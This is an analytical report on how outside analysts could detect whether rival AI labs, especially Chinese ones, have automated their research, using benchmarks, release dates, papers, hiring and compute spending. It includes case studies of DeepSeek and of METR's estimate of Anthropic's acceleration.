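Stolen methods are harder to recognise, because the thief still has to train a model, and the gain looks like the result of its own good idea. The company that developed the method is best placed to identify it, because it knows whether the rival's new technique matches one it never published. American officials can ask American companies about such matches. A match would not prove theft, because the rival could also have learned the technique from a researcher who changed jobs or discovered it independently.

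Ideas also spread quickly by legal means. According to Epoch AI's essay, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information about the system was public.

An analyst can check whether published ideas explain a rival's faster progress by comparing it with other labs behind the frontier. If Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all speed up a few months after an important paper, the paper is a likely cause. It is a weaker explanation if only Moonshot speeds up, because the others could read it too. Suppose the rival's pace rises by 7 points a year on a capability index while the pace of similar labs rises by 5. Only the remaining 2 points need an explanation specific to the rival. This comparison fails if the other labs are automating their research at the same time.

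### New training methods and longer answers

A new way of training is probably the hardest cause to rule out. Reasoning models raised the pace across the industry from 2024, and the faster pace lasted well over a year, so a lasting acceleration may still have come from one human idea. Reasoning training and automated research also both tend to work best where a computer can check the answer.

Other labs' experience helps to distinguish a new training method from automation. Once rivals learn a new method, they should get similar gains from it, as they did within months of OpenAI's o1. Automation should produce a stream of improvements, so the lab would stay ahead even after others had copied the first few. In the months before rivals copy the method, an outsider may be unable to tell the two apart. Automated researchers might also have invented the method.

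Models can also score higher because they use more compute to answer each question. The analyst can check this by running the old and new models with the same limit on the length of their reasoning. Suppose an old model scores 50% using 10,000 tokens per question and a new one scores 60% using 40,000. If the new model drops to 51% when limited to 10,000 tokens, most of the gain came from longer reasoning. Better training may still have contributed, because the old model might gain nothing from 40,000 tokens. The analyst should therefore compare the models at several limits. This is straightforward with open weights. With an online service, the analyst may have to estimate compute from prices, response times and any token counts the company reports.

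### More people, more data and familiar tests

A lab can speed up by hiring more researchers or by paying people to produce better training data. Paid data work is a large industry. Surge AI, a supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, according to Epoch AI. Chinese labs could expand this work at home. One writer from Zyphra thinks that China has plenty of suitable experts and that its labs train on other models' outputs mainly because it is cheaper.

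If progress comes from bought data, there should be contracts and job advertisements for it, and the model should improve most in the fields that data covers. If the lab has more staff, total output rises but output per person stays about the same, whereas automation should raise output per person.

Training aimed at well-known tests is easier to check for, because it raises scores on public tests more than on held-out ones. If progress speeds up just as much on new private tests, the speedup must have another cause. A larger speedup on public tests is weaker evidence of such training. Benchmarks give automated researchers a clear target, so a lab that had automated its work might also improve fastest on public tests.

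### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Ten days later, FDD's *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025) noted that, according to the company, R1 compared well with leading Western models. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, assuming chips rented at $2 an hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute behind R1 is about a tenth of its speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1.

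R1 surprised American officials, although they had received one accurate forecast of when a competitor would catch up. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it told senior officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 arrived about five months later. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), said the shock was that the first lab to catch up was Chinese.

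The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* lists several public signs of DeepSeek's progress: admiring profiles in the Chinese press from 2023, published work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and large subsidies for computing in Hangzhou. Some Pentagon staff had reportedly tried DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations still professed surprise, which, according to the article, suggests that intelligence agencies had not warned them what DeepSeek had achieved. What the agencies knew remains classified.

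An analyst looking for automation could easily have raised a false alarm about Chinese models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index at about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 points in January 2025. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the frontier rose by about 16 points over those 16 months, so Chinese models must have gained about 39 points, more than twice as many. Combined with a disclosed cost of a few million dollars, that gain would have left what looked like an enormous residual.

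Later explanations of DeepSeek's success involve people, borrowed knowledge and chips:

- **The cost trend.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. Willison quotes Amodei calling it "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Amodei added that DeepSeek's total spending was not so different from that of American labs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.
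- **Original methods.** Epoch AI credits DeepSeek's researchers with two inventions. MLA shrinks the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, and GRPO simplifies reinforcement learning by grading several answers to a question against each other.
- **Chinese researchers.** The Hoover Institution found that nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek's five papers had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left for school or work.
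- **Distillation.** OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's models, according to The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*.
- **Undisclosed resources.** A senior American official said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, The Japan Times (2025) reported.

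Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip controls, but a rough calculation supports the point about cost. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes him as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million and efficiency improves sixfold each year, an equally good model would cost about $7 million to $11 million seven to ten months later. V3 cost a little less than that, and Amodei considered it weaker than Sonnet.

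Distillation cannot fully explain R1. DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without examples of another model's reasoning. This worked, though R1-Zero was less efficient and somewhat erratic. Reasoning training was also a recent breakthrough that several labs were racing to reproduce, and it improved efficiency far more than most new methods.

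None of these accounts gives AI a leading role in DeepSeek's research. An analyst who waited would have seen the gap grow again, to about 9 points by November 2025. A chip shortage could have slowed even an automated lab, but the simpler explanation is that DeepSeek caught up quickly and then had less left to copy.

### Why catching up is weak evidence

Epoch AI's essay describes three ways a lab with little compute can compete: inventing better methods than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only the first gives it a real chance of overtaking the leaders, because the other two mainly help it catch up.

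A simple model shows how this affects the follower's pace:

follower's pace = own research + c × gap

Here c is how quickly copying closes the gap. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, the follower's own research adds 8 points a year, and c is 1, so copying adds one point a year for each point of the gap. When the follower is 26 points behind, it gains 8 + 26 = 34 points a year. Copying adds less as the gap shrinks, and the gap settles at 6 points, where the follower gains 8 + 6 = 14 points a year, the same as the leader.

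Suppose automation makes the follower's own research 50% more productive, raising it from 8 to 12 points a year. The follower speeds up for a while, but its pace returns to 14 points a year once the gap has narrowed to 2 points. The only lasting sign of the automation is the smaller gap. If the follower's own research rises above 14 points a year, it overtakes the leader and keeps pulling ahead.

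While a lab is far behind, fast progress is weak evidence of automation, and steady progress is weak evidence against it. The lab's pace is more informative once the gap is nearly closed, because copying can no longer explain much of it. A lab that keeps gaining at the same rate then must be doing more original research or using more resources.

Methods that nobody else has can provide similar evidence, and they may appear earlier. A lab that is still behind overall might publish an architecture that works better than anything its rivals use, which it cannot have copied from a public source.

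Chinese analysts also have an advantage when they study the leading American labs. Those labs have no stronger foreign model to distil, so the analysts can rule out one major alternative explanation for fast progress. But the labs do learn from Chinese papers and open models, and from each other.

### Where this reasoning fails

A lab can pass the frontier without automating its research. OpenAI did so with o1 when people still did most AI research, and DeepSeek's researchers invented MLA and GRPO while the company was still behind the frontier. A lead can rule out simple copying, but not human talent or additional compute. To attribute the lead to automation, an analyst would need to show that the lab was producing such advances faster than its staff and chips could explain.

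Distillation can also sometimes produce a model that outperforms its teacher. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which for a time was ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus model, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. Lambert considers it unlikely but possible that a Chinese lab could surpass an American model this way, by combining several teachers and adding its own reinforcement learning.

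It may also be unclear where the frontier is. Anthropic has not made its Mythos models available to the general public, so a rival could overtake every public model and still be behind. Similarly, the big labs may already know about a method that looks new to outsiders. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether this was true of the approach behind R1-Zero.

The opposite failure, in which a lab automates much of its research but remains behind, is more dangerous for a government that relies on this test. It may already have begun on a small scale. Anthropic's September report says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and advance its model architecture research. Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, judge answers and filter training data, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic does not say how much of the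 labs' research this covered, and its account does not suggest full automation.

A follower can therefore automate research before it has built its own frontier model, by using one from the country it is trying to catch. This also complicates the test of cutting off access, because a lab that lost Claude would lose both a research tool and a source of training data. If its progress slowed, an analyst could not tell which loss was responsible.

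## Reading release rates, research papers and hiring

Release dates, research papers and job advertisements are much easier to collect than benchmark scores or compute estimates. But a company can change any of these three without speeding up its research, so an analyst has to know how automation would affect each one and what else could have the same effect.

### Release dates at four Chinese companies

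The rate depends heavily on what counts as a release. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists fourteen dates on which the company released or upgraded a model from the launch of V3 on 26 December 2024 to October 2026, an average of one every 51 days. Most were upgrades, and an analyst who counted only new generations would find three: V3 in December 2024, V4 sixteen months later, and V4.1 less than five months after that.

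Moonshot released at least eight models between July 2025 and October 2026, or about one every two months. Yet The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) puts the company's usual gap between major releases at six months. The six-month figure fits if the major releases are Kimi K2 (July 2025), K2.5 (January 2026) and K3 (July 2026).

Zhipu launched GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, according to Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched*, and added at least five more models to the family by the end of November. The next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late.

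| Company | Period | Releases of any kind | Average gap | New generations | Gap between generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 26 December 2024 to October 2026 | 14 | 51 days | V3, V4, V4.1 | 16 months, then under 5 |
| Moonshot | July 2025 to October 2026 | 8 | About 2 months | K2, K3 | 12 months |
| Zhipu | February to November 2026 | 6 | 57 days | GLM-5 (GLM-5.5 still to come) | Over 9 months so far |

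Alibaba released an updated version of Qwen3-235B in July 2025 and Qwen3-Max two months later. An analyst who tracked only downloadable models would have missed Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offers only as an online service.

Even the date of a single release can be unclear. Codersera reports that Zhipu shipped GLM-5.1 in March, with early access for paying subscribers, while SemiAnalysis gives 7 April as the public release date. DeepSeek previewed V4-Pro in April and released the finished version in August. An analyst can reasonably use either the early date or the full release date, but switching between them will make the pace appear to change when it hasn't.

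Two rules Epoch AI uses to count model releases would help here. The first counts a company's main numbered models and leaves out minor variants. The second counts only models that beat every earlier score. If applied to Moonshot's models alone, the second rule would exclude Kimi K2.7 Code.

### What automation would do to the gap

Automation should shorten the gap between small updates proportionally more than the gap between new base models. Suppose an update takes 60 days, of which 40 are engineering and 20 are training on a fixed number of chips. If AI makes the engineering four times as fast, the update takes 30 days, a cut of half. Suppose a new base model takes 180 days, half of them engineering and half training. The same speed-up cuts this to about 112 days, a reduction of less than 40%.

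The updates matter because some of them bring large gains. SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. Zhipu reported that the model improved by about 50% on the company's own coding test. By DeepSeek's own measurements, its October upgrade of V4.1 Flash raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 31.2 to 42.3 in 37 days.

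DeepSeek's recent releases seem to fit the pattern that automation would produce. On 31 July 2026 the company began a run of five releases in eleven weeks. The four gaps between releases leading up to the run averaged 78 days, and the four gaps within it averaged 20 days.

The gaps between DeepSeek's releases range from 7 to 144 days, so some swings will happen by chance. If releases arrived at random at a steady average rate, four gaps would have a one-in-twenty chance of averaging less than 29% of the average of the four before them. DeepSeek's fell to 25%, which passes this rough test, but the evidence is weaker because the start of the run was chosen after seeing the data.

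What DeepSeek released suggests more ordinary causes for the run. Two of the five releases were finished versions of models it had previewed in April, and for the smaller of these it had only redone the post-training. A third added vision to the small model without improving its work on text. Another, V4.1 Flash, had a new architecture, but it was the smallest model in its family and so probably quicker to train than a flagship. The fifth was the October upgrade. DeepSeek had also raised $7 billion in May, two months before the run began. AI may have helped with any of this work, but the release dates alone are little evidence that it did.

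### Why frequent releases can look like faster progress

A company's best public score stays flat between releases, even if its research is advancing every day. The score therefore lags further behind the research at a company that releases rarely than at one that releases often. When a company starts releasing more often, its public score catches up with its research, which looks like an acceleration.

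Suppose a company's models improve steadily by one point a month. It releases a model every six months for a year, then one every month. The table shows the average score over each half-year.

| Months | Best public score | Score interpolated between releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 100 | 103 |
| 6 to 12 | 106 | 109 |
| 12 to 18 | 114.5 | 115 |

The best public score rises by 6 points and then by 8.5, an apparent acceleration of about 40%, while the interpolated score rises by 6 points both times. Epoch AI interpolates by drawing a straight line from each record-setting model to the next and reading off a score for every day in between. This gives each month the same weight, however many models came out in it, whereas a trend line that treats every release as one data point follows the busiest months most closely.

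Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions with and without interpolation in its study of whether AI progress had accelerated. That study covered an industry in which some company is always releasing something. A change in release schedule matters more when the analyst is watching one company.

Interpolation cannot fill in the months since the last record until the next one is set, so it helps least with the most recent period. It also cannot remove the luck involved in setting records. Suppose measured scores scatter by 2 points around a model's true ability. If a company releases two equally good models, the better score will be about 1.1 points too high on average. If it releases six, the best score will be about 2.5 points too high. Because releasing more models gives a company more chances at a lucky score, it is safer to fit the trend to all its main models than to its records alone.

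### Chips, copying and safety pauses

A company's release schedule also depends on how much compute it can get. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects its six-month gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in foreign data centres.

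If the gap between Moonshot's releases does double, its researchers and AI agents could still be producing ideas as quickly as before but waiting longer for chips to train on. An analyst who relied on release dates could mistake that chip shortage for a halving of research speed. The analyst would learn more if Moonshot lost its overseas chips and still released models six months apart. Moonshot must then have found replacement chips, trained smaller models or become more efficient, and the analyst would have good reason to find out which.

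Zhipu's releases show how a steady stream of updates can hide a delay. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. According to one of the newspaper's sources, American companies' safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay, and the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. A simple count of releases would include GLM-5.4 but would not show that GLM-5.5 was late. The account of the delay comes from anonymous sources, and Zhipu had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

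Safety policy can interrupt the schedule too. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 for safety reasons, and the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered its most capable models. Because OpenAI disclosed the pauses, a Chinese analyst could allow for them. An undisclosed pause at a Chinese company would be hard to distinguish from a chip shortage or a decision to keep a finished model for internal use.

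### Papers per researcher

If AI does more of the work behind each paper, a lab should produce more research with the same staff. The simplest measure is

output per researcher = papers published in a year / researchers employed that year

Measuring papers per researcher requires rules for counting both. Labs often write papers with universities, so an analyst might credit a lab according to its share of the authors, counting 0.4 of a paper if the lab supplied four of the ten. For the number of researchers, Chan and colleagues would leave out business and legal staff and anyone building products on top of existing models. Published headcounts are usually less detailed. Estimates for 2026 put DeepSeek at about 400 employees and Moonshot at about 300, without separating researchers from other staff.

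An analyst can also count researchers from author lists, but this misses people who work only on unpublished projects. Suppose a lab has 200 researchers who publish 40 papers a year, or 0.2 per researcher. It then moves half of them to secret work. The analyst now sees 20 papers and 100 authors, which is still 0.2 each, and can't tell from the ratio that half the lab has stopped publishing. The analyst should therefore track the number of papers and the number of active authors separately, as well as the ratio.

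A more basic weakness of paper counts is that AI can speed up writing papers more than it speeds up discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that monthly submissions in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, to the preprint site arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. The number of mathematicians in the field cannot have doubled in six months, so papers per mathematician must have risen sharply. METR warns that submissions are not a measure of discoveries.

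A lab could show the same rise with little change in its research. Suppose a paper takes 100 days, 70 for the research and 30 for the writing. If AI does the writing instantly, the lab can publish about 43% more papers a year without doing the research any faster. Researchers may also start writing up minor results that didn't seem worth the effort before.

Measures closer to real progress have risen less than the number of papers. METR also looked at seven public records of algorithmic efficiency and, as of August 2026, found no clear acceleration in any of them. One was the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as quickly as possible. AI was credited with five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the improvement. Software security shows a similar gap. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45%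 over the previous six months, but the number that attackers had exploited grew by only 10%. That gap may narrow, since exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

METR collected the data with AI agents and says it probably still contains mistakes. It stresses that companies may be making undisclosed algorithmic discoveries. The public contests may also understate what AI can do, because Anthropic has limited how much its public Fable 5 model will help develop frontier language models.

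An analyst can correct for part of the inflation in paper counts by comparing a lab with its field. If the rival's papers and machine-learning papers in general have both increased by 60%, AI writing tools are enough to explain the rise. If the rival's papers have tripled, something specific to the rival is also contributing, though it could be a recruitment drive rather than research automation.

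It is better to count the ideas that other labs adopt, since a competitor will not use scarce compute on a weak idea just because someone wrote it up well. In September 2025, DeepSeek introduced its sparse attention, which lets a model handle long texts with less compute. By the following February, Zhipu had built it into GLM-5, according to Zhipu's release notes, *New Released*. If competitors began adopting a lab's methods twice as often, that lab would almost certainly be doing more useful research. However, there are few such cases each year, and each takes months to appear.

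### When the papers stop

Researchers may also stop publishing when their work becomes sensitive, and the missing papers can be a clue. In the best-known example, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover a form of nuclear fission in 1940, searched foreign journals in early 1942 and found that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Many papers on the subject had appeared in 1939, and the field's leading physicists could hardly all have lost interest. Flyorov concluded that the United States was working on an atomic bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too.

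Flyorov was right that the work had become secret. American physicists had begun withholding papers on fission in 1940. But the missing papers didn't show how far the work had got. When Flyorov wrote, nobody had yet built a working reactor, and the first bomb was more than three years away. The Soviet government also had British documents about bomb research, which its spies had obtained in 1941.

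If an AI lab stopped publishing, its rivals would get the same kind of clue, but a weaker one, because AI companies have strong commercial reasons for secrecy. Chan and colleagues note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing the compute used for pre-training in 2024. A Chinese analyst therefore learns little from the lack of detailed papers on how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models. An American analyst would learn more if Chinese labs stopped publishing their methods, because several still do and the change would be noticeable.

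How long a silence must last before it means something depends on how often the lab used to publish. If papers appear at random at an average rate of λ a month, the chance of seeing none for t months is

P = e^(−λt)

If a lab averages one paper a month, a three-month gap would happen by chance about 5% of the time. If it averages four a year, the same gap would happen 37% of the time, and the analyst would have to wait nine months to reach 5%. These figures assume papers come out at random times. Papers actually tend to cluster around conferences and model launches, so the analyst would need to wait longer.

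The disappearance of one topic can be more revealing than a fall in the total number of papers. Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from physics journals while papers on other subjects kept appearing. A similar sign today might be a lab that used to publish regularly on AI agents that run experiments and no longer does, but still publishes on everything else. It would be worth checking whether the researchers who wrote those papers had left the lab.

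An analyst can also check whether DeepSeek publishes its major techniques before releasing the models that use them. *DeepSeek V4*, a timeline of that model's release, shows that the company posted a paper on one of V4's main techniques on 31 December 2025, almost four months before the model came out. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, was the last author, which suggests that the company took the work seriously. The paper appeared during DeepSeek's longest gap between releases, when a count of models alone would have suggested that little was happening. If a later DeepSeek flagship used a major new technique that no paper had described, that would suggest the company had become more secretive, and the analyst would have less reason to treat its remaining papers as a fair sample of its research.

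### Hiring and headcount

Job advertisements may be evidence of which work a lab expects to automate, because labs divide research between engineers and scientists. Toner and colleagues distinguish research engineers, who write the code for experiments, watch training runs and fix bugs, from research scientists, who think of hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get compute. AI has so far helped most with the engineering. A company that lays off junior engineers and recruits scientists may therefore expect AI to take over the engineering soon, but not the science.

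Such a shift is evidence of what managers expect, and they may be wrong. It could also come too late. Toner and colleagues warn that a lab might sideline its researchers before it changes its hiring. The researchers would still have jobs and online profiles, so the lab would look normally staffed to an outsider.

Total headcount is even harder to interpret. It might fall if a few people with AI tools could do the work of many, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive. If AI did nine-tenths of the work on every project and a person had to do the rest, each researcher could handle ten times as many projects, and a company with enough chips would have more reason to hire. Demand for researchers would collapse only when AI took over the last tenth. Headcount could therefore keep rising until full automation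 was very close, and a rival could be badly mistaken to find that growth reassuring.

Chan and colleagues point out that staff numbers also change with funding, the job market and company strategy. Moonshot had 40 employees when it received its first funding, and the money it has raised since is enough to explain its growth to about 300. Counting research staff separately helps, because a company may be shrinking its research teams while expanding its sales force.

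It also helps to compare the lab's hiring with that of other employers. If banks and software companies are also hiring fewer junior programmers, the cause is probably an AI tool that anyone can buy, or a weak job market. A fall confined to one AI lab would be better evidence that the lab is automating its own research. DeepSeek is a good candidate for this comparison because it has long recruited many people straight from university, so a halt would be easier to see there than at a company that had always preferred experienced staff.

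These labs are small, however, so their hiring figures can shift by chance. Suppose a lab advertises 40 research jobs in one half-year, 20 of them junior, and 40 in the next, 14 of them junior. The junior share has fallen from 50% to 35%, but a fall at least that large would happen by chance roughly one time in ten. Combining several half-years would give a firmer answer, but it would take longer.

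Chan and colleagues also suggest using pay or compute budgets to estimate how unequal researchers' performance is. AI tools may help some people much more than others, so a widening gap could be an early sign that the tools have become powerful. Outsiders seldom see pay or compute budgets, but they can collect headcounts and hiring trends from sites such as LinkedIn. This method works better for American labs than for Chinese ones.

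### The share of spending that goes on compute

If AI replaces human work, a lab should spend more on chips relative to salaries. Chan and colleagues call this the capital share:

capital share = R&D spending on compute / total R&D spending × 100

Suppose a lab spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff and everything else, for a capital share of 60%. It then spends another $30 million running AI agents that do research, and the share rises to 69%. The share would also reach 69% if the lab had instead spent the extra $30 million on a larger training run, or if it had changed nothing and the price of its chips had risen by half.

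Chan and colleagues would separate these cases by how the lab uses its compute. A lab that is automating its research should devote more compute to running models for its own staff, particularly relative to what it uses to serve customers. The comparison helps because an ordinary growing business would need more compute for both.

A foreign analyst will rarely have either figure. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, and even a company that publishes its total research spending may not separate spending on chips from spending on staff. Analysts can roughly estimate the compute bill from data-centre leases and chip purchases, but they still won't know what the chips are being used for. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of these figures, which could inform a company's own government but not foreign analysts.

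## Checking the method on labs whose automation is partly known

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published some internal figures on automation or on the pace of their research. An analyst can compare these figures with what outsiders could see, to check whether the outside evidence would have led to the right judgement. Anthropic is the best test because it has disclosed the most and METR spent eleven weeks checking its account.

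### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Yet in August, Claude led only about 26% of the company's research and development, and did none of it fully autonomously. A foreign analyst who saw only the first figure might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had nearly finished automating its research.

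Code output per engineer is just as hard to interpret. According to Anthropic, it was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 when Claude could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the resulting eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Staff give even higher figures for the newest internal models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal reports of a twelvefold speed-up.

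These figures describe how Anthropic's staff work, but a rival would mainly see how fast the company's models improve.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR measured the pace of improvement directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings.

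The main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks capabilities on well-specified tasks are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

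The result depends partly on Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in slope afterwards, could fit the data from the public models alone. That explanation is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a moderately steeper slope also fits quite well.

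| Analysis | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Estimate before Anthropic added its latest internal models | About 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper slope | 1.63 |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The index may have understated the scores of Anthropic's older models, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to public benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case an index covering all developers would understate Anthropic's gains. METR also warns that the newest models are close to the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further improvement hard to measure.

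METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first rose in late 2025. Readers cannot check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

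### What outsiders could have seen

An analyst watching the industry's frontier would have missed the change for most of the year. METR dates it to October 2025, but in June 2026 the frontier on Epoch AI's index was still rising by 14 points a year, as it had since September 2024. Anthropic had been behind the frontier, so its models could improve quickly without setting many records.

In November Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. Extending the June trend to the model's release date gives about 168, so Fable 5.2 was about 6 points, or five months of progress, ahead of the trend. The top of Epoch AI's 90% band in June was about 5 points above the trend, so the score was just outside the expected range. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed the index's statistical model in November.

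An analyst who followed Anthropic's models separately could have done better. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist uses only Epoch AI's public index and finds that the slope of Anthropic's scores roughly doubled in late 2025. This is close to METR's estimate, although the data are sparse and noisy.

Outside experts still underestimated the speed-up while it was happening. After Mythos Preview was released, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Both followed American companies closely and could read their system cards. A foreign intelligence agency studying a more secretive lab would probably find the speed-up harder to judge.

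Anthropic's public statements did not settle the question either. In August it wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied 1.97. A reader abroad could not have told from the public statement whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97.

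The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met if the pace doubles and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic's securities filing warned that the company might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed it.

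### Whether automation caused the change

nostalgebraist gives the most developed alternative explanation. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace then doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and the industry's frontier did not speed up twice. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. On this view, research automation is not needed to explain the break.

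This objection is serious because the new slope looks much the same under either explanation. OpenAI's pace stayed high for well over a year after its own break, so Anthropic's sustained pace does not show that AI is responsible. METR's finding about compute does not show this either, since a better training method would also raise the pace without faster growth in total training compute. METR partly agrees, saying that non-AI factors probably influenced the change in late 2025. Its case that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration depends on evidence it cannot publish.

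METR's judgement still carries weight, because its staff saw the internal data and could have reported that AI mattered little. An outsider without that judgement could have estimated the size of Anthropic's acceleration from the public record, but could not have identified its cause and could reasonably have attributed all of it to reasoning training.

The case also shows that calculating automation from pace can be very misleading. Cotra infers from a doubling of capability growth that algorithmic progress runs about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally, researchers' productivity has to rise by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused, Cotra estimates that productivity rises by a factor of about 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to 10.

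The figures used earlier for the contributions of algorithms and compute give a similar result. If capability growth rises from 0.55 to 1.05 units a year and compute still supplies 0.25, algorithmic progress must have risen from 0.30 to 0.80, or about 2.7-fold. Squaring this gives a sevenfold gain in labour. By Amdahl's law, AI would have had to take over at least 86% of the work. If plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work, as in Tadepalli's model, the minimum share falls to about 53%.

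The calculation gives 86%, but Claude led 26% of the work. The calculation overshoots partly because it treats each task as either done by AI or not, while much of Anthropic's gain seems to come from people and AI working together. In the July sample, AI was at least a close collaborator on more than 90% of the work. The calculation also overshoots because it attributes the whole acceleration to AI. A rival that read 86% as the share of research running without people would be badly wrong, and might conclude that Anthropic was close to a red line.

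### OpenAI's training loss

OpenAI provides a different kind of test because it has published a long series of measurements of its own models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), contains the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that developers try to reduce in pre-training.

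*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. It fits two lines with a break, much like the test for a change in capability growth. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

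Capability scores show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR researchers put forward on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, so a large improvement in prediction need not raise test scores by as much. METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its main research.

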